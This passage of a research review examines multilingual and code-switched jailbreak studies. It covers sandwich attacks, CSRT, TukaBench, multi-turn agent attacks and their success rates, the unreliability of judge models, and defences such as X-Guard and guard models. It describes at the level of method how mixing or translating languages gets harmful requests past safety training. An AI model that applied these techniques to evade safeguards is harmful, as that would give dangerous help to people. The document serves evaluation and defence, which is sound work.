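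Claude 3 Opus's replies did have human labels. Claude and GPT-4 each labelled these replies after Google had translated them, and disagreed on six. The human annotator agreed with Claude on four and with GPT-4 on two. This is almost no evidence about which model is the better judge, because a split at least this uneven would happen 69% of the time if each were equally likely to be right.

When the two models translated the replies themselves, Claude labelled more of its own replies as safe, while GPT-4's labels hardly changed. The choice of translator can therefore change a label even when the reply and the judge stay the same. The annotator also read Google's English version, so any mistranslation carried over into the labels used as ground truth.

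### How reliable the judges are

Later work suggests that these problems are common. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) compared a judge model's labels with human labels in ten languages and found a discrepancy of more than 5% in six of them. Jailbreaks had more discrepancies than any other test category in every non-English language where they were tested. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, cites earlier findings that judge models are particularly inconsistent in low-resource languages.

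Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that judge models assessed overt harm such as violence more reliably than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. Different judges also often disagreed about the same reply.

Some studies check their judge against people. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in 12 South Asian languages, bilingual reviewers audited a 5% sample of GPT-4o's labels and reached a kappa of about 0.64, well below the 0.86 Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-4. Yoo and colleagues had one author label 120 replies. GPT-4o's harm labels correlated with the author's at 90.4, apparently on a scale of 100, compared with 61.0 for the guard model Llama Guard. All 120 replies were to mixed-language prompts, so the check can't show whether GPT-4o mislabelled ordinary English refusals.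 Such errors may be one reason for the study's surprisingly high English rates.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a formula for how a judge's mistakes affect the result:

reported rate = (harmful replies caught × true rate) + (harmless replies flagged × (1 − true rate))

Here "caught" and "flagged" are the shares of each kind of reply that the judge calls harmful. With invented numbers, a judge that copes worse with mixtures can reverse a comparison:

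| Replies | True rate | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 95% | 5% | 23.0% |
| Mixed languages | 30% | 60% | 2% | 19.4% |

Mixing languages made this model more harmful, but the study would report that it made the model slightly safer. An overall accuracy figure for the judge would hide the problem because it averages error rates that differ between the two conditions.

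### Refusals that contain harmful content

The simplest way to judge replies is to check them against a list of refusal phrases, as Xu and colleagues did. An English list won't match an apology in Javanese unless someone translates the reply first. The method also assumes that a reply either refuses or does harm.

A model can apologize at the start of a reply and still go on to answer, which is how 19.7% of Llama 3 8B's replies could count as both refusals and answers. The order can also be reversed, as in one example from Yoo and colleagues where Llama 3 70B began by following a harmful request and then refused it.

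If the 19.7% refers to the CSRT prompts, as it seems to, the rest of the breakdown follows from the model's harm and refusal rates:

| Llama 3 8B, CSRT prompts | Refusal phrase | No refusal phrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 19.7% | 13.9% | 33.6% |
| Not harmful | 25.4% | 41.0% | 66.4% |
| Total | 45.1% | 54.9% | 100% |

Counting every reply without a refusal as harmful would give a success rate of 54.9% instead of 33.6%. It would miss the 19.7% of replies that apologised but answered anyway, and wrongly include the 41.0% that were harmless but didn't refuse. The rule would therefore misclassify about 61% of replies, judging by GPT-4o's labels. The two kinds of error partly cancel out in the total, which makes the rule look more accurate than it is.

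More detailed scoring doesn't necessarily solve this. StrongREJECT, a published set of instructions for judge models, combines a refusal label *r* (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise) with ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) the reply is:

score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) ÷ 8

If the judge treats an opening apology as a refusal, the score is zero whatever comes after it. Nguyen and colleagues count only scores above 0.5 as successes, so a reply rated 3 and 3 fails because it scores exactly 0.5, while one rated 4 and 3 succeeds.

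### What a toxicity scorer measures

Song and colleagues judged their back-translated replies with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that publishers use to moderate comments. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Song and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe if it scored above 0.3 on any of ten measures: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity, threats, sexually explicit language, flirtation, attacks on an author, and attacks on another commenter.

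The scorer does not measure whether a reply gives dangerous instructions. "Stir two spoonfuls into warm water and wait ten minutes" has the same calm tone whether the substance is yeast or something harmful. Among the categories that Song and colleagues tested, the scorer is better suited to hate speech and explicit content than to malware. Song and colleagues' rates probably leave out some politely worded harmful replies.

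The scorer can also count safe replies as harmful. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which it labelled replies opposing hate speech as hateful, so a refusal that explains what is wrong with a hateful request might count as unsafe. Using ten scores gives more chances for this error.

Song and colleagues explain that a toxicity score of 0.5 means five in ten readers would find the text toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this kind of reading, writing that the scores don't correspond to agreement among annotators and that Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset in which half the text was toxic. A threshold of 0.3 therefore has no clear meaning outside the data it has been tested on.

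They also report that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 to 90 English words, a limit missing from its published documentation. If a longer reply began with a harmless introduction, the harmful part could go unscored. Song and colleagues don't say whether they split long replies into pieces.

These problems also affect the English baseline, so they are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 0% to about 22% on GPT-4o. But they make the size of the rise uncertain, particularly because only the mixed replies were translated.

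Repeating the measurement will soon be impossible because the service will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw also retrained the scorer without numbering the versions, and when other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

### Counting a success in any language

Once each reply has a label, researchers have to decide how to combine the labels across languages. Suppose they send the same ten requests in Spanish, Polish and Thai. The model answers requests 1 and 2 in Spanish, 3, 4 and 5 in Polish, and 1 again in Thai. The average success rate across the three languages is 20%, the highest rate for a single language is 30%, and the share of requests that worked in at least one language is 50%. A paper could correctly report any of these figures as its attack success rate.

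The difference grows with the number of languages. With ten languages and a 15% chance of success in each, the earlier formula for repeated independent attempts gives

1 − (1 − 0.15)^10 = 1 − 0.197 ≈ 80%

In practice the attempts aren't independent, because some requests are easier to get answered in every language. Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT's average rate of harmful replies across the nine languages other than English was 10.19%. If the languages were independent, at least 62% of requests would get a harmful reply in one or more of them, but the measured figure was 44.76%. For GPT-4 the corresponding figures are 42% and 27.30%.

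A similar gap appears when one attack has many possible settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested two families of attack on three models. The share of requests that worked in at least one setting was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the success rate of the best single setting.

Any-language counting is reasonable for studying a patient attacker, who can try every language and keep the answer that works. It is much less informative about someone who asks a question once in their own language. It also needs a baseline with the same number of attempts, so an attack in ten languages should be compared with ten attempts in English.

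Judging errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, independently each time, the measured any-language rate for ten languages would be 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%, even if no reply was harmful.

### One attack, ranked first and last

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They ran eight existing jailbreaks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using the same 50 requests from AdvBench. They judged the results with a search for refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences between replies, and a larger model (Qwen3-30B) given the StrongREJECT instructions.

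None of the eight jailbreaks mixed languages, but one translated each request into the four low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues had used and counted the best result. These are average success rates over the three models for four of the attacks and for the plain requests:

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
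| Automated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No jailbreak | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks by the first two measures and the least successful by the last. The researchers read the 50 selected replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help with the request either. GPT-4 often did the same in 2023 with requests in Hmong and Guarani.

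Translation did worse than the plain English request when Qwen3-30B scored the replies. These small models probably understood the four languages too poorly to give useful answers, so the result doesn't show that translation fails on more capable models. Qwen3-30B found far more successes than the classifier did for persuasion and nested fiction, so strictness alone doesn't explain its scores for translation.

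The number of attempts changed the ranking too. On Vicuna, automated rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and nested fiction on 32%, but rewriting had up to 25 attempts at each request and nested fiction had one. With at most five attempts each, nested fiction reached 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. (Rewriting also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may not account for the whole drop.)

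The researchers then sent Llama 2 each English request 100 times without a jailbreak. In the main experiment, it had refused all 50 plain requests by every measure. Over 100 attempts, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% when judged by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Much of the success of a multilingual attack that tries many combinations could therefore come from the number of attempts.

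Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment or check any of the judges against independent human labels. Qwen3-30B also helped to write the persuasion prompts, which may have inflated its score for them. Even with these weaknesses, the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is wide enough to show that the choice of judge matters.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and they must measure them accurately. A medical trial would break the first condition if it set three-year survival on one drug against two-year survival on another. The main studies of mixed-language prompts differ at least as much:

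| | Sandwich attack | CSRT | Multilingual Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 50, some of them mild | 315 | 120, all clearly harmful |
| Choice of languages | tuned to the model | the same ten for every request | best of more than fifty mixtures |
| Text judged | English translation | original reply | English translation |
| Judge | GPT-4, then a person | GPT-4o | Perspective API |
| Highest rate on a GPT-4 model | 38% | 26% | 40% |

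The sandwich attack and Multilingual Blending look almost equally successful here, but that is a coincidence of two different measurements.

### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, a test on 50 requests gives an imprecise rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty. For a measured rate *p* from *n* requests, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

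where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The 50% that Qwen3-30B reported for repeated English requests means 25 successes in 50. That gives (0.538 ± 0.144) ÷ 1.077, or about 37% to 63%. The same formula applies to results from the mixed-language studies:

| Result | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich attack on Claude 3 Opus | 14 of 50 | 28% | 17% to 42% |
| Sandwich attack on GPT-4 | 19 of 50 | 38% | 26% to 52% |
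| Sandwich attack on Bard | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69% to 90% |
| CSRT on GPT-4o | 82 of 315 | 26% | 21% to 31% |

The intervals account only for chance in which requests a study used. They don't account for a biased judge, a bad translation or a prompt tuned on the test questions. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many requests.

Sending the same request in more languages provides less evidence about other requests than adding new ones would. Yoo and colleagues, for example, generated 160,965 prompts from only 315 requests. Treating each prompt as a separate trial would make the confidence interval far too narrow for predicting what happens with other requests.

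### What a multilingual test should publish

Nguyen and colleagues provide a long checklist for jailbreak studies in general. Adapted to mixed-language prompts, a sound test would publish:

- its definition of success, with the judge's version, instructions and threshold
- the original replies and the translations that the judge saw, under controlled access if they are dangerous, with the version of the translation tool
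- labels from bilingual people who read the original replies, and the judge's rates of missed and false successes in each language condition
- the number of attempts at each request, with the average, best-language and any-language rates
- results for the same requests in plain English and in each single language, with equal numbers of attempts
- results for harmless requests in the same layouts
- the method for choosing the mixtures, and whether the researchers chose them on the same requests they used for the final rates
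- the outcome for every request, so that others can calculate intervals and compare attacks request by request

The bilingual labels would probably be the most expensive item, and a small sample of them gives only a rough estimate of a judge's error rate. If a judge wrongly flags 5 out of 100 harmless replies in a language, its false-positive rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. If errors are independent across ten languages, a 2% rate would cause 18% of requests to be wrongly counted as successful in at least one language, and an 11% rate would raise that to 69%.

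## How far the attacks carry across commercial models

A claim that an attack works "across models" can mean three things. The method may work on each new model after an attacker adapts it, for example by changing the languages or the instruction. The same prompt may work unchanged on a model it wasn't designed for, which is transfer in the strict sense. Or the weakness may persist in models released later.

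The original sandwich study mostly provides evidence that the attack can work on different models when the prompt is retuned, because Upadhayay and Behzadan reworked the prompt for most of the six models they tested. Their closest case of transfer was Claude 3 Opus, which answered a prompt much like the one they used on GPT-4. Testing the other two claims requires different experiments.

### The same prompt on another model

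The CSRT results of Yoo and colleagues are better evidence that an unchanged prompt can work on many models. GPT-4o wrote one set of mixed-language prompts, which succeeded more often than plain English prompts on all six models with full results. But nobody had tuned those prompts to a particular model, so no tuning was lost when they were used on another.

Cahyono tested what happens to prompts that were tuned elsewhere. The attack uses an open model's internal refusal score to decide which words of a request to translate. Cahyono built prompts this way on six open models of seven to nine billion parameters, with requests from three public test sets, and then sent the prompts unchanged to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI. Two other kinds of prompt went through the same test: randomly code-switched ones modelled on CSRT, and English ones with a suffix that a computer search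 had optimised. The open-model column averages the published rates over the six models and three test sets:

| Prompts | Open models | GPT-4o-mini | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised code-switching | 85% | 35.5% | 42% |
| Random code-switching | 67% | 13.9% | 21% |
| English with an optimised suffix | 51% | 29.3% | 58% |

A random mixture worked on GPT-4o-mini about one time in seven. Some of the drop comes from the number of tries, since each method had up to eight rounds per request on the open models. But that can't be the main reason, because the random prompts worked 71% and 38% of the time on two of those models in the first round alone.

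Cahyono attributes the transfer of the optimised prompts to the refusal direction, which many models share. The suffix prompts don't fit this explanation well, because they kept a larger share of their success than the optimised prompts did without targeting the refusal direction.

It is also unclear how much the choice of words contributed. GPT-4o reworded each request in less explicit English before any translation. When Cahyono left out the rewording, the optimised prompts succeeded on the open models only 57% of the time on average, below the 67% for random code-switching. Cahyono doesn't mention rewording the random prompts. If they weren't reworded, the rewording could account for the whole advantage of the optimised prompts on the open models, and perhaps on GPT-4o-mini as well. Cahyono did not test transfer without the rewording.

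The rewording also weakens the abstract's claim that the prompts transferred without access to a closed model. GPT-4o, which comes from the same developer as the target, wrote the starting text and judged the result of every round. It is also unclear which model was the target, because the abstract and the results table give GPT-4o-mini while other passages give GPT-4o. The six open models answered none of the plain English requests, but no such figure is given for GPT-4o-mini, so its rates in the table cannot be attributed entirely to the attacks.

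*The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested one prompt design on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-R1. The paper calls DeepSeek-R1 closed-source, although its developer has published the weights. The design combines a sandwich with three other jailbreak techniques. Each prompt is entirely in English or entirely in Chinese, so despite its title the study does not test mixed-language prompts.

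Its value here is that Huang and colleagues also removed the techniques one at a time. Removing the sandwich shows what the harmless questions add when they are in the same language as the harmful one, a comparison missing from the original sandwich study. They used 32 questions, asked each one 25 times, and had bilingual researchers label the replies:

| Model | English, full prompt | English, no sandwich | Chinese, full prompt | Chinese, no sandwich |
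|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.2% | 22.2% | 38.5% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 68.0% | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.1% | 79.1% | 76.6% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-Max | 79.7% | 75.3% | 89.3% | 80.8% |

The sandwich added an average of three percentage points to the attack's success rate. It helped most on GPT-4o, where the other techniques had succeeded least often, and it made the attack less successful on Gemini 1.5 Pro in Chinese. The sandwich might add more when used without the other techniques.

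The same experiment suggests why attackers retune their prompts for each model. In Chinese, one of the other techniques raised Qwen-Max's rate by 15 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 17, even though the full prompt had some success on both.

### Mixtures on newer models

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested true mixed-language prompts on models much newer than those in the 2024 studies. People in Nigeria wrote 343 harmful requests in English about local institutions, conflicts and scams. Native speakers then adapted the requests into seven African languages, correcting machine translations. For six of these languages, a small model also drafted versions mixed with English, and human annotators corrected them.

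The result is close to how many bilingual people write. A harmless request in the same style, mixing Swahili and English, would be:

> Nisaidie kupanga birthday party ya dada yangu next weekend.

It means "Help me plan my sister's birthday party next weekend."

Akinode and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge and sorted replies into refusals, deflections and harmful answers, the same three labels as in the speech study by Ceccatelli and colleagues. These are the rates of harmful answers. The last two columns are averages over the six languages:

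| Model | English | One African language | Mixed with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.6% | 17.2% | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7% | 28.9% | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.8% | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 22.2% | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.3% | 22.2% | 18.8% |

Mixed-language prompts succeeded less often than plain English on five of the seven models in the table, and were at most about one point better on the other two. They also succeeded less often than prompts in a single African language on every model except DeepSeek 3.2.

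Mixing up to ten languages nearly doubled GPT-4o's rate in the CSRT experiment, but the mixed prompts in TukaBench raised it by less than a point. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o between the two tests, but a simpler explanation is that the prompts differ. Every mixture in TukaBench combines English with only one other language, and this kind of pairing also had little effect in the speech experiment. The TukaBench results therefore may not mean that developers have fixed the problem since 2024.

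Akinode and colleagues suggest that English fragments help a model understand a request, which it may then refuse or comply with. The refusal rates fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 refused 83% of the English requests, 75% of those in a single African language and 83% of the mixed ones. The results therefore leave open whether newer models would answer a sandwich prompt, or a sentence that mixes several languages without English.

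How the researchers selected requests may also hide some of the effect. Before translating the requests, they removed those that GPT-5.2 trivially refused in English. The English wording of the remaining requests is therefore unusually good at avoiding refusal, at least on GPT-5.2, and a translation may lose that advantage.

These models were still vulnerable to other jailbreaks. Akinode and colleagues also ran an automated search that tries many misspelt versions of a prompt. In English, it raised GPT-5.2's rate from 9.3% to 19.8% and Grok 4.3's from 23.6% to 34.1%. The search gets many attempts at each request, so comparing it with a single mixed-language prompt isn't fair, but it shows that these rates could go higher.

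### The odd results for Gemini

Two Gemini models behaved differently from the rest, and from each other. The figures are again averages over six languages:

| Model | Prompt | Harmful | Deflected | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One African language | 13.6% | 12.6% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mixed with English | 14.3% | 36.9% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One African language | 2.7% | 59.9% | 37.4% |
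| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mixed with English | 26.8% | 9.0% | 64.2% |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, mixing languages raised the rate of harmful answers by 24 points, by far the largest increase in the study. The rate rose by at least 18 points in each of the six languages, so a single translation can't explain the result. At face value, one of the newest models tested was also the most vulnerable to mixed-language prompts.

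The 24-point rise should be treated with caution. If English words just made the requests easier to understand, deflections should have fallen on both models, but they almost tripled on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also deflected about 22% of harmful requests in plain English, compared with 2% to 9% for the other models, and it is unlikely to have misunderstood that many. Blank or cut-off replies could also have been labeled as deflections, though Akinode and colleagues do not discuss this. The rise is a reason to examine the model more closely, but the finding won't be settled until someone repeats the test.

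The judge, GPT-4.1, is another source of doubt. For a sample of 50 requests in six African languages, it gave the same label as the majority of three native speakers 65% of the time. Agreement was 80% in Swahili and 57% in Amharic. The speakers labelled 26% of GPT-5.2's replies and 47% of GPT-4o's as harmful. Across all the study's prompts in these languages, GPT-4.1 labelled 9% and 24% as harmful. The gap suggests that the published rates are too low, although the sample may have contained more difficult requests.

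Newer models still answer mixed-language questions less accurately than English ones, which limits how useful their answers are to an attacker. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports a test on 2,879 ordinary code-switched questions, with no harmful requests. Scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.9 points lower on mixed questions than on English ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 7.6 points lower. These two models and DeepSeek-V3.2 all scored lower on mixed questions than on English ones, but higher than on questions entirely in the other language. Yoo and colleagues found the same order in 2024 when they compared English, mixed and Bengali questions.

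There seems to be no published mixed-language safety test of the newest flagship models.

### Plain translation on newer models

More studies have tested newer models with requests in one language at a time. Their results show whether the weakness that mixed-language prompts exploit is still there, but not whether those prompts work.

TukaBench includes the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, translated without any change of content. Nobody had filtered these against GPT-5.2, so they give a cleaner comparison with English. The second column averages the rates for all seven African languages:

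| Model | English | Seven African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0% | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.0% | 19.3% |

The gap between languages has nearly closed on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave harmful answers to 58% of the requests in Yoruba and 2% in English. A user's risk therefore depends heavily on which model a service runs, and high-volume services commonly run cheaper models.

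Marx and Dunaiski (2026) report more reassuring results for single translated requests in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, using 47 MultiJail requests machine-translated into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. When the requests were sent one at a time, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time. Its highest rate was 17.4%, in Zulu.

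The two studies agree more closely than they seem to. Both tested Swahili and Xhosa, for which GPT-4o's rates in TukaBench were only 9% and 11%. The higher TukaBench average comes mostly from Amharic, Igbo and Yoruba, at 20% to 22%, which Marx and Dunaiski did not test.

Marx and Dunaiski overstate the improvement since 2023, however. They compare their low attack success rates with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues reported for Swahili on ChatGPT. That figure must come from the experiment that put an English jailbreak instruction before each request, because without the instruction the success rate was below 50% in every language. The fair comparison is with the average of about 10% for plain translated requests, and the decline from that is modest. Marx and Dunaiski also used an unusual set of 47 requests, keeping only those whose translations scored well above average on three measures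 of quality.

### Conversations of several turns

Marx and Dunaiski had much more success with conversations in which the harmful aim emerges over several turns. They took 55 English conversations in which human testers had jailbroken models, machine-translated the user's turns, and replayed them to the same seven models. In English, the success rate ranged from 52.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% on GPT-4o-mini. In Swahili it ranged from 41.8% to 70.9%, and in Xhosa and Zulu it never exceeded 58.2%. Translation generally weakened this attack, and many replies in Xhosa and Zulu were irrelevant or nonsensical.

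In a second experiment, native speakers corrected the opening message and then carried on the conversation themselves with three of the models. The average success rates were:

| Language | Replayed by machine | Human tester | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
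| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages. (Their conclusion also gives gains of 28.6 and 30.6 points for Xhosa and Zulu, which don't match these results.) But the testers also adapted each message to the model's last reply. That could matter a lot, because the English rate rose by 15 points without any translation, a larger rise than in any other language except Afrikaans.

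Xhosa and Zulu had the worst machine translations but gained less than English, which suggests that better translation was not the main cause. The testers' skill also varied widely, with the three Zulu speakers succeeding 29% to 79% of the time. Human involvement clearly helped, but isolating the effect of translation would require testing the same messages in both machine and human translations.

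Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, studied agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser or an email account to carry out a task. An automated attacker split each harmful task into stages and pursued them over several turns, with up to ten plans per task. The researchers ran 176 versions of 44 tasks in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. The attacker wrote in one language throughout each run:

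| Model | English | Range over six other languages | Success in any of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.3% | 46.6–52.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.7% | 60.2–68.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 85.2% | 80.1–89.2% | 98.9% |

To compare languages, they estimated how quickly the attacker succeeded. The hazard ratio does this for each language:

hazard ratio = chance that the next plan succeeds in that language ÷ the same chance in English

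Both chances are for tasks on which every earlier plan has failed. A ratio of 1 means no difference from English, and a ratio of 2 means that each new plan is about twice as likely to succeed as in English. On Gemini 3 Flash, the 95% intervals were above 1 for French (1.04 to 1.64), Ukrainian (1.11 to 1.79) and Urdu (1.18 to 2.08). On Qwen3-Next, they were below 1 for Hindi and Telugu. On GPT-5.1, all six intervals included 1.

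Talokar and colleagues conclude that lower-resource languages do not consistently make agents easier to misuse. Their results support this, since French raised the risk on Gemini 3 Flash and Telugu didn't. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference between languages, but the results don't rule one out. English had the lowest success rate of the seven languages, and the interval for Hindi ran from 0.98 to 1.95, which is compatible with anything from no effect to nearly double the risk.

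Poorer answers in other languages don't seem to have hidden weaker refusals here, since GPT-5.1 scored between 70 and 78 out of 100 in every language on harmless versions of the tasks. The judging was also more reliable than in most multilingual studies. When people checked a sample of conversations in all seven languages, 98% of the refusals the judge flagged were real, and the judge caught 93% of the refusals in the sample.

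Talokar and colleagues present the last column of the table as the risk from an attacker who can switch languages. The column counts a success in any language and is based on up to seventy plans per task instead of ten, so the extra attempts probably explain part of the increase. It does not measure the effect of mixing languages in one prompt.

### Requiring an answer in another language

Addagada (2026), in *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, asked whether a non-English answer would strengthen a jailbreak that already works. The jailbreak, which an earlier study had tried only on OpenAI's models, disguises a harmful request as a data-completion exercise. Addagada kept the English prompt, added an instruction to give the answer in Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and tried it on two Google models with 30 general requests and 30 about financial crime:

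| Model and requests | English | Spanish | Hindi | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, general | 80.0% | 72.4% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, general | 89.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, financial | 96.7% | 90.0% | 69.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, financial | 100.0% | 62.1% | 60.0% | 33.3% |

The rate fell in 11 of the 12 non-English conditions. Addagada tests this against chance as if each condition were a fair coin toss, in which case the probability of at least 11 falls is

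(12 + 1) ÷ 2^12 ≈ 0.003

The true probability is higher because the conditions aren't independent. The three languages in each row share one English baseline, so a baseline that came out high by luck would make all three look like declines. Baselines so close to 100% also left almost no room for an increase. Even so, several of the declines are far too large to be noise, including the one from 100% to 33%.

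Addagada's main explanation is that the models wrote vaguer answers in Hindi and Arabic, which the judge then marked as failures. This trade-off between refusal and answer quality is a plausible explanation for the general requests, but it can't explain the largest drop, which was on the financial requests, because Gemini 2.5 Flash often ignored the instruction to reply in another language and answered those in English. It did so in 78% to 89% of cases for Spanish and Arabic. Addagada suggests that the instruction itself prompted refusals on these requests.

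The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two models under test. When Addagada repeated the experiment on a smaller scale and had a model from another company grade the same replies, the two judges agreed closely (kappa of 0.86) and the pattern was the same. The paper is a single researcher's first draft, based on one run of 30 requests per condition.

The design is closest to the part of the Multilingual Blending experiment that paired an English request with a mixed-language reply. There, asking for a mixed reply helped the attacker on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o. The two experiments suggest that changing the language of the answer can help an attacker when a weakly guarded model would otherwise refuse, but can weaken the attack when another jailbreak has already overcome the refusal.

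## Defences and what they cost

A service can look for a harmful request at three points: before the prompt reaches the chat model, inside the model, and after the model has written its reply. Researchers have proposed safeguards for all three, but only some of their tests used mixed-language text:

| Defence | What it examines | What it decides | Text in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating and splitting | the prompt | what to translate before a guard model reads it | sandwich prompts |
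| Guard model | the prompt | safe or unsafe | several kinds of mixture |
| Language-independent detector | the prompt | jailbreak or harmless | one language at a time |
| Safety training | the prompt, inside the chat model | answer or refuse | one language at a time |
| Reply screening | the reply, often with the prompt | show or withhold | one language at a time |

### Translating and splitting the prompt

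Upadhayay and Behzadan built X-Guard partly as a defence against their own sandwich attack. Its first component identifies a prompt's language and checks whether it has the sandwich layout. English text goes straight to a safety model. A translation model first translates anything else into English, one question at a time if the prompt is a sandwich. The safety model then writes a short assessment of the English text and labels it safe or unsafe.

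X-Guard was tested on 100 sandwich prompts in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese, half of them harmless. It labelled 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter guard model from Meta. Labelling every prompt safe would have scored 50%.

Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms, but the F1 score, which was also published, depends on how the errors divide between harmful and harmless prompts. If that score is an average over the two groups, as the other results suggest, the published figures are possible only if each guard made just one kind of mistake. Llama Guard's 38 mistakes were almost certainly missed attacks, since it also misses most sandwich prompts in other tests. X-Guard either missed 17 of the 50 harmful prompts or wrongly flagged 17 of the 50 harmless ones, an error rate of 34% in either case. Wrongly flagging that many harmless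 prompts would make the system very unpleasant for ordinary multilingual users.

X-Guard's main weakness is translation. Its labels were 97.2% accurate on 500 model replies in English, but accuracy averaged 70.4% when the same replies were translated into 132 languages. X-Guard doesn't translate English text, so the drop must come from translation, either when the researchers built the test set or when X-Guard turned the text back into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to translation failures. They had extended a model pre-trained on about 50 languages to cover 132, and they describe the system as a proof of concept.

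They don't specify whether the safety model reads the translated questions together or separately. Judging each question separately would stop the harmless questions around it from influencing the verdict, but it would give the safety model more chances to be wrong. If the model flags 2% of harmless questions and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one question in a harmless list of five about 1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10% of the time.

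### Guard models on mixed prompts

The first systematic test of guard models on code-switched prompts is now mainly of historical interest. Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, gave four guard models the MultiJail requests in English, in other languages, and in the mixed versions from CSRT. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags):

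F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Every MultiJail request is harmful, so a flag is never wrong and precision is always 1. That makes it possible to recover the share of requests each guard caught:

recall = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

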